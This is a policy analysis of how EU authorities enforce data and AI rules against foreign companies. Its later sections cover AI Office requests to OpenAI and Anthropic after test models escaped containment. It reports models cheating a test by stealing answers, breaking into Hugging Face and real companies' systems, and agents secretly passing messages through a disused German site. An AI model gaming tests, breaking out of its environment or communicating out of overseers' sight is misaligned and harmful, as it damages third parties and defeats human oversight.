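Clearview AI, an American company, sells police forces a face search engine built from photos it copied from the internet. By 2024 it had more than 50 billion photos, according to Fortune (2024). Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found that copying these photos breached the GDPR and fined the company nearly €100 million in total, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

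Clearview had not paid any of its fines by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom with Italy's IrpiMedia. The French regulator ordered the company to stop in 2021 and got no reply. Clearview skipped its hearing the following year. When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, its chief legal officer replied that Clearview had no place of business or customers in the EU and that it did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. Clearview appealed only the United Kingdom's fine, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*.

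The Greek authorities tried to deliver their decision through the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address, but nobody came to receive it. Italy tried the same route and got no reply, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Collecting the fine was a larger problem that delivery would not have solved, because no treaty obliges American courts to collect such a fine and Clearview had no assets in the EU to seize.

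Regulators have since looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and began to examine whether the company's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could in principle lead to prison sentences for executives.

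The Clearview case is too pessimistic a precedent for most AI companies. Developers that sell access in the EU have revenue there to protect, and a developer with no European customers would often fall outside the AI Act's rules for models. Clearview most resembles a company that gives its model weights away and earns nothing in Europe.

### Platforms with a business in Europe

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has dealt with companies that have much more to lose. Its early cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu all involved information requests but moved at very different speeds.

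TikTok's case was the quickest. In April 2024 the Commission gave the company 24 hours to hand over a risk assessment for TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok missed the deadline. Within days the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself. In August the company made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

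The other cases took far longer. The Commission questioned X in October 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. It questioned AliExpress in November 2023 and accepted binding commitments from it in June 2025. It sent Temu a first request in June 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for doing too little about illegal products. As Christoph notes, none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office took as long as the Commission did with X and Temu, any fines resulting from the August letters would come in the second half of 2028.

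AI Act cases may not move at exactly the same pace, because the two laws require different things. The Commission had to examine how large platforms dealt with millions of posts and products. Under the AI Act, it can establish within minutes that a summary is missing, but judging whether a company's security against theft is adequate could easily take as long as the platform cases did.

#### The Temu inspection

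In December 2025 Commission officials spent four days inspecting Temu's premises in Ireland under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission act against companies whose support from a non-EU government distorts competition in the EU. On 31 July 2026 the Commission sent Temu's owner, PDD Holdings, and its Irish subsidiary a formal statement of grounds with its provisional finding that they had failed to meet several requests for information about Temu's EU operations, its IT systems and specific business records, according to Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026).

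The company risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese online retailer Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating* (2026). The fine would be for obstruction alone, whether or not Temu received any improper subsidy. Temu disputes the findings and says it cooperated fully and met every request, according to Income Magazine's *Temu respinge afirmația Comisiei Europene*. The finding is provisional, so it is evidence that the Commission is willing to pursue incomplete answers, but not yet of what a court will accept.

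Within 24 days, the AI Office had sent its first letters. A recipient's lawyers would have had a recent example of a charge over missing information, and the maximum fine for that is three times as high under the AI Act.

### Nuctech and data held in China

A European authority may demand records that Chinese law forbids a Chinese company to hand over. Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, has brought such a conflict before the EU's courts.

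In April 2024 the Commission raided Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. According to A&O Shearman, officials asked for the mailboxes of certain employees who are Chinese citizens, which were stored in China on servers managed by a Chinese parent company. The subsidiaries' court case was the first to challenge a Commission inspection decision under the regulation, according to VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), which was written by Nuctech's own lawyers.

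Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, arguing that complying would break Chinese law. The court refused on 12 August 2024. JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* gives two of the court's reasons. The administrative penalties in China would mostly be financial, and Nuctech had not shown that they would threaten its survival. The criminal provisions would apply only if Nuctech disclosed the data without prior approval, which it could still request. The court also saw no evidence that the European subsidiaries were unable to access the data, according to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024).

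Skadden concludes that the Commission may request information from companies outside the EU to assess possible breaches of EU law, and that the reasoning matters for other regimes, including the Digital Services Act. But this was an interim order, which decides only whether a measure should wait until the full case is over. At the hearing in the main case on 14 April 2026, Nuctech told the judges that it had handed over data "under duress" (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*). The judges asked whether how Nuctech had organised its IT might undermine enforcement. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) described both the case and the Commission's investigation as still open.

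#### The Chinese rules

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about €600,000), much less than the AI Act's maximum of at least €15 million. But the authorities can also revoke a company's business licence, and few Chinese developers would risk that for the European market.

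In April 2026 China introduced a regulation against what it considers unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. The Ministry of Justice first used it on 15 May, when it banned anyone from carrying out the Commission's demands in the Nuctech case or helping with them. Possible penalties include fines, trade restrictions and bans on leaving or entering the country, according to Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues (2026) in *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified*. Chinese companies that suffer losses can also sue for damages in Chinese courts.

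The second use came on 19 August, five days before the AI Office sent its letters. The ministry blocked the Commission's demands to JD.com, an online retailer that wants to buy the owner of the MediaMarkt electronics shops. According to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026), the Chinese authorities objected that the Commission had demanded extensive and unnecessary information about activities within China.

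These announcements give a company a better excuse, because it can now show European judges an explicit government order instead of having to persuade them that Chinese law forbids disclosure. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) doubts that this will persuade EU courts. In trade cases where Chinese banks withheld loan records, the Commission has repeatedly drawn unfavourable conclusions and won in court. In a case about coated paper around 2010, for example, it replaced the missing figures with the much higher interest rates of lower-rated companies in Taiwan.

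The AI Act's articles on information requests and model evaluations contain no such rule. The Commission can't assume that a model exceeds the compute threshold just because its developer didn't answer. It could still designate the model on other evidence and fine the developer for not answering.

#### What a Chinese AI developer could hand over

If the AI Office asks Moonshot AI how much compute it used for Kimi K2.5 and how it handled copyright opt-outs, and the records are in Beijing, Moonshot might need the Chinese government's approval to answer. It could argue that a short explanation written for the AI Office is not stored data, or that an office supervising product rules is not a law-enforcement body, but neither argument is safe enough to rely on without asking the government first.

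The training-content summary is much easier to provide, because the company publishes it rather than handing it to a foreign authority. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have all published one, so Chinese law evidently does not prevent it. Confidential technical documentation is harder to provide, because even sending a copy to an authorised representative in the EU might need approval.

### What the home governments have said

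Both Chinese announcements concern the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, not the AI Act, but the Ministry of Justice makes the broader claim that the EU may not use its own laws to demand large amounts of information located in China. The ministry threatens countermeasures if the EU continues. It could raise the same objection to a detailed request for a Chinese laboratory's training records. The AI Office could reduce that risk by asking narrow questions about models on sale in the EU.

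The US government addressed the AI Act more directly in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to argue against the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code anyway three months later. That February, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance had warned foreign governments against tighter regulation of American technology companies, but his examples were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

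The US government's strongest reaction has also been to the platform rules. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. Officials who consider fining an American AI company would have reason to expect similar treatment. That could make the Commission slower to impose a fine, but it should have less effect on its requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the requests about their incidents.

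### What separated the companies that cooperated

| Case | Presence in the EU | Result | Time from first demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy | Users, but no office or representative | Order against processing Italians' data | 2 days |
| Clearview AI | None | Nearly €100 million in fines, none paid by April 2025 | About 4 years |
| TikTok Lite | Irish subsidiary, large EU revenue | Withdrew the rewards | Under 4 months |
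| AliExpress | Dutch subsidiary, large EU revenue | Binding commitments | 19 months |
| Temu, illegal products | Irish subsidiary, large EU revenue | €200 million fine | 23 months |
| X | Irish subsidiary, EU advertising revenue | €120 million fine | 26 months |
| Temu, subsidies | Irish subsidiary, large EU revenue | Provisional finding of obstruction | About 8 months |
| Nuctech | Dutch and Polish subsidiaries | Handed over data under protest; court case open | More than 2 years |

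Revenue seems to matter most. TikTok gave up a feature to protect the rest of its European business. A subsidiary also matters, because officials can inspect its premises and seize its assets, and judges may expect it to get records from its parent.

A representative does less. It gives an authority somewhere to send a letter, which would have saved the Greek consulate trouble, but it usually has no control over the company and holds none of its money. In a January 2025 interview with Kroet, Christakis asked about companies without a representative, "Even if they fine them, are they going to pay?" DeepSeek has had a representative since May 2025, but the Italian order was still in force eight months later.

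On this evidence, the large American developers will answer the AI Office. They sell subscriptions and API access across the EU, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have Irish subsidiaries. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, is in a similar position, though Chinese law complicates it. A smaller Chinese laboratory with little paid business in the EU can more easily ignore a request.

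The comparison has some limits. National authorities enforced the GDPR against DeepSeek and Clearview, each within its own country, whereas the AI Office acts for the whole EU, so a company that defies it risks losing a much larger market. In the subsidy cases, the Commission has leverage that the AI Office lacks, because JD.com needs its approval to complete a purchase, while an AI developer doesn't need approval to release a model. The platform cases are the closest match, since the Commission enforces both the law used in those cases and the AI Act, and bases fines under both on worldwide turnover. But these cases are a biased sample, because the Commission chose the companies for their very large European audiences.

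### When other companies host the model

An open-weight developer's models can be widely used in Europe even if the developer has almost no presence there, because cloud companies and other businesses can download the weights from a public repository and run them on their own machines. The Italian order of January 2025, for example, applied to DeepSeek's own service and did not stop anyone from running its R1 model elsewhere. Microsoft had begun offering R1 on its cloud platform the day before the order.

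If the AI Office found that such a developer had breached its duties and asked it to withdraw the model, the developer could close its own app and API to people in the EU and take down its official upload, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has a copy can keep using it, change it, or upload it again under another name.

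If the developer ignored the request, the AI Office would have to turn to the hosts, over which it has weaker powers. It can request that a provider withdraw a model, but a repository or cloud company that offers the model unchanged doesn't normally count as a provider. The Berlin authority faced this problem in June 2025, when it reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the apps in their German stores.

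A withdrawal could still greatly reduce lawful use. Banks, public bodies and big cloud companies would probably drop a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, even if the order did not bind them. The Dutch warning to Clearview's potential customers relied on the same caution, although those customers risked a penalty. The developer would also have to consider its next model, which nobody has downloaded yet.

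The value of withdrawing a model after its weights are public depends on the breach. If the problem is copyright, withdrawal helps because most of the commercial benefit comes from the kind of company that would stop using the model. If the model helps people break into computer networks, withdrawal helps less because the users who matter most are the least likely to delete their copies, so safety questions are far more useful before the weights are public. If the training-content summary is missing, withdrawal would be the wrong remedy, because authors can still learn from a late summary what went into every copy in circulation.

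## The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether the Act covers models under test

The Commission has named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests under the AI Act. It asked them about models that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents.

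### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers, and that one of them was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

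Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such cases, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The company blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before making their incidents public.

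More incidents came to light in September. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had used a disused German site for two months to pass messages to one another. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying, "We have seen many losses of control recently." On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). On 1 October, Faisal writes, OpenAI said it had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

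### Whether the October requests were new

According to Uuk, the AI Office asked both companies about every breach of containment and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The sources differ on when it sent these questions.

| Date of report | Source | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | dpa-AFX | The Commission has demanded information from both companies after the cyberattacks |
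| 9 October | Dunya News, carrying Reuters | The Commission has not identified the companies it contacted in August |
| 14 October | Euronews | The AI Office sent requests after judging the companies' voluntary documents insufficient |
| 24 November | Uuk | The Commission has asked both companies for additional information |
| 25 November | European Commission | The scientific panel has contributed questions since its meeting of 9 October |
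| 5 December | Faisal | The AI Office sent the requests on 14 October |
| 6 December | Stanciuc, following Bloomberg | The Commission sent the requests in October |

Faisal's date for the first request can't be right, because dpa-AFX had reported a request five days earlier. The date is probably that of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin and the Euronews article. Faisal also says the requests covered the three subjects that Virkkunen listed in Dublin, but those fit the August letters better.

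The panel's questions were new, but the request that dpa-AFX reported on 9 October could have been the August letter. It was more likely a separate request about the incidents. The Reuters report slightly supports this, because it said the Commission had identified none of the August recipients, which would have been wrong if Virkkunen had been naming two of them that day. But the Reuters reporter may not have seen the dpa interview.

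Virkkunen also confirmed to Reuters that the Commission had requested information from Chinese AI start-ups, so the dpa interview is not the only source for this.

### The prospect of formal proceedings

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. People familiar with the matter said proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced nothing further.

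Opening proceedings would mean only that the Commission suspects a breach. The companies' lawyers would surely challenge any fine for the July escapes themselves, because EU law generally forbids penalties that did not apply at the time of the conduct. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers only on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed their incidents.

The Commission could avoid the problem by looking at failures that continued after 2 August. If a company had not updated its risk assessment by September, for instance, that failure would fall within the period when fines were possible, as would a misleading answer to the requests.

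### What the Act exempts

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market". The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 similarly excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

Article 2(6) separately exempts models that exist solely for scientific research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes this exception from the exception for product-oriented research. OpenAI and Anthropic would mostly have to rely on the product exception. Even an internal research model would have trouble qualifying as purely scientific if the company used the findings to build products.

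Article 2(8) also has an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on its patients. OpenAI wasn't trying out a product on Hugging Face, so the Commission would struggle to use this exception, even for a test in which a model breaks into a real company.

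### The argument that the tests are exempt

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made the critics' case to Euronews, saying the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," as quoted by Bot Mutiny. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service.

The Act's wording favours him on that second point. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, which it hasn't done if the model escapes. "Putting into service" fits no better, because the Act uses that term for systems and ties it to their intended purpose.

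Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that there is no agreed view on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing. He described the Act as product legislation, which depends on concepts such as placing on the market. Several of the AI Office's remedies also depend on the model having been placed on the market. The Office can ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, but that achieves nothing if the company never offered it.

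A practical argument against regulating tests is that companies might test less aggressively if every accident in a test could lead to a fine. Developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and Article 55 itself requires adversarial testing. The argument is a good one against punishing a company for what its tests find, but much weaker against requiring it to keep the tests contained.

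#### Models that were already on the market

Scannell describes the exemption more broadly than Article 2(8) does. The article covers testing before a model reaches the market, but not the testing that companies continue afterwards. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU at the time of the test, the exemption did not apply to it. The same goes for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

Whether the exemption applies depends on the date of each test run. Anthropic's review may have included runs from before Opus 4.7's release, and the exemption would still be available for those. The companies know these dates, and the AI Office could get them by asking for details of each incident.

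The Commission could argue that the Act covers even OpenAI's internal research model if that model came from the same large pre-training run as one OpenAI was selling. It could rely on its guidelines to say that both were versions of a model already on the market. A court might not accept this, because the guidelines aren't binding and OpenAI hadn't given the research version to anyone outside the company. The argument wouldn't apply if OpenAI trained the research model separately.

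### The argument that the Act applies

The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Virkkunen likewise told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

Some of the Act's wording supports the view that it covers models under test, because that wording would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Under Recital 115, in the preamble, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the compute threshold, which can happen before training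 is finished.

The critics have a reasonable answer, at least for models that never reach the market. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models, and the definition in Article 3 excludes models still in development. Article 55's reference to development could mean that a company that releases a model must be able to show how it managed the risks while building it. On this reading, a company that releases a model in October may have to account for how it tested the model in July, but it would have no such duty if it never released the model.

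#### An escape that affects the EU

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower justification. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny.

The comparison to a laboratory leak explains why a regulator would care, but it doesn't provide a legal basis. Governments that want to prevent laboratory leaks generally regulate the laboratories, whereas the AI Act expressly excludes much of the work done in AI laboratories. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention impact on the EU market, but that definition determines which risks a provider has to manage, not which companies are providers.

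The official's position also has a timing problem. A company can't carry out a risk assessment on the day its model escapes. If it broke the law by not doing one, the duty must already have applied during testing, when the official says the Commission won't enforce it. The position is easier to defend as a statement of priorities, meaning that the duties apply throughout but the AI Office will act only when an accident has consequences outside the laboratory. Read that way, it relies on the lifecycle argument and isn't a separate argument.

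#### A failure of risk assessment

Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. For a model on the market, this is the Commission's best argument, because the test itself wouldn't have to be illegal.

Suppose a company sells a model in the EU and has told the AI Office that the model is unlikely to escape human control, but the model then breaks out of a test. The Commission can use the escape as evidence that the company's assessment was poor, just as it could use a published experiment. The company's violation would be failing to adequately assess a model that people in the EU are using, which Article 2(8) does not exempt.

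The Commission would still have to show that the assessment was inadequate, and an accident alone doesn't prove that, because even a careful company can have one. Gori draws a parallel with EU product liability law, which lets a manufacturer defend itself by arguing that it lost control of the product unwillingly. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Examining what the company did seems right for Article 55, since the article is about what the provider does.

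#### What the Commission has already said

According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a report required under the AI Act about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. If the Act required a report, it must have applied to that incident, and the Commission would find it awkward to argue otherwise now.

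OpenAI filed a report about the German site. A company may report an incident as a precaution or to honour its commitments under the Code of Practice, so OpenAI didn't concede that the Act applies by filing. According to The Next Web, nobody has said which obligation OpenAI filed under.

The Code gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Harshvardhan Pandit, who works on the AI Accountability Lab's survey of training-content summaries, suggested to Soares that the AI Office check whether companies are keeping commitments like these. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so the AI Office could judge their conduct against a clear standard. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act to models that the Act exempts.

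Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs. The last power he listed to Soares, restricting or recalling "dangerous models placed on the EU market", doesn't help the Commission with a model that was never placed on that market.

### Whether anyone in the EU has to be affected

OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Tech Policy Press describes Hugging Face as American too. None of the accounts places the tests in the EU. The Commission therefore asked both companies whether the EU was affected. According to Bloomberg's sources, it wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations based there.

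Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, and that Hugging Face operates globally. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups also says that AI systems attacked European IT systems. OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations, so it is fairly likely that at least one was European, but neither company has published a list. Less is known about the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered.

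How much the answer matters depends on whether the model was on the EU market when it was tested. The table compares a plain reading of Article 2(8) with the unnamed official's position.

| Model under test | Organisations affected | Does Article 2(8) exempt the test? | Does the official's condition for enforcement apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Some in the EU | No | Yes |
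| Already on the EU market | None in the EU | No | No |
| Not on the EU market | Some in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Not on the EU market | None in the EU | Yes | No |

The two readings conflict most over an unreleased model that reaches an organisation in the EU. This may well be what happened at Hugging Face, if OpenAI's account of the research model is right.

#### If nobody in the EU was affected

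If both companies truthfully answered that no organisation in the EU had been affected, the Commission could still continue its inquiry into a model already on sale there. Article 55 covers risks at EU level, and a risk can exist before anyone in the EU is harmed. If Claude Opus 4.7 had broken into a company in Ohio, the AI Office could still ask whether customers in Ohio and Lyon were using the same model, and whether Anthropic's risk assessment had considered such behaviour. But it would find it harder to show that the matter was urgent or serious enough for a large fine.

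The Commission would have very little legal basis left for acting on an unreleased model. According to the official, the Act becomes enforceable only after an impact on the EU market. The Commission could still argue that the Act's duties begin with pre-training, but it would then be claiming authority over an American company's tests of an American model that had affected only people outside Europe. Article 2 gives little support for a claim that broad. The argument about a shared pre-training run might still work if the facts support it.

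The companies would have had good reason to answer the requests in any case. Both sell other models in the EU, and the AI Office must know which model was involved in a test, and when the company released it, to tell whether Article 2(8) exempts the test. A provider that withheld these details because it considered the test exempt could be fined if a court disagreed.

If a court sided with the critics, the AI Office might try to prevent the next escape by asking for stricter safeguards on models already on the market. Pandit told Soares that regulators should clarify what safeguards they can require, which might include limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. He also pointed out that a company can answer a demand about one model by shutting it down and using another.

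An exemption from the AI Act would not protect the companies from other laws. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with applicable EU law, so if an escaped model copied the customer records of a business in Lyon, the business could still complain to the French data protection authority. It could also report the break-in to the police, although French prosecutors would have to decide who, if anyone, had intended it.
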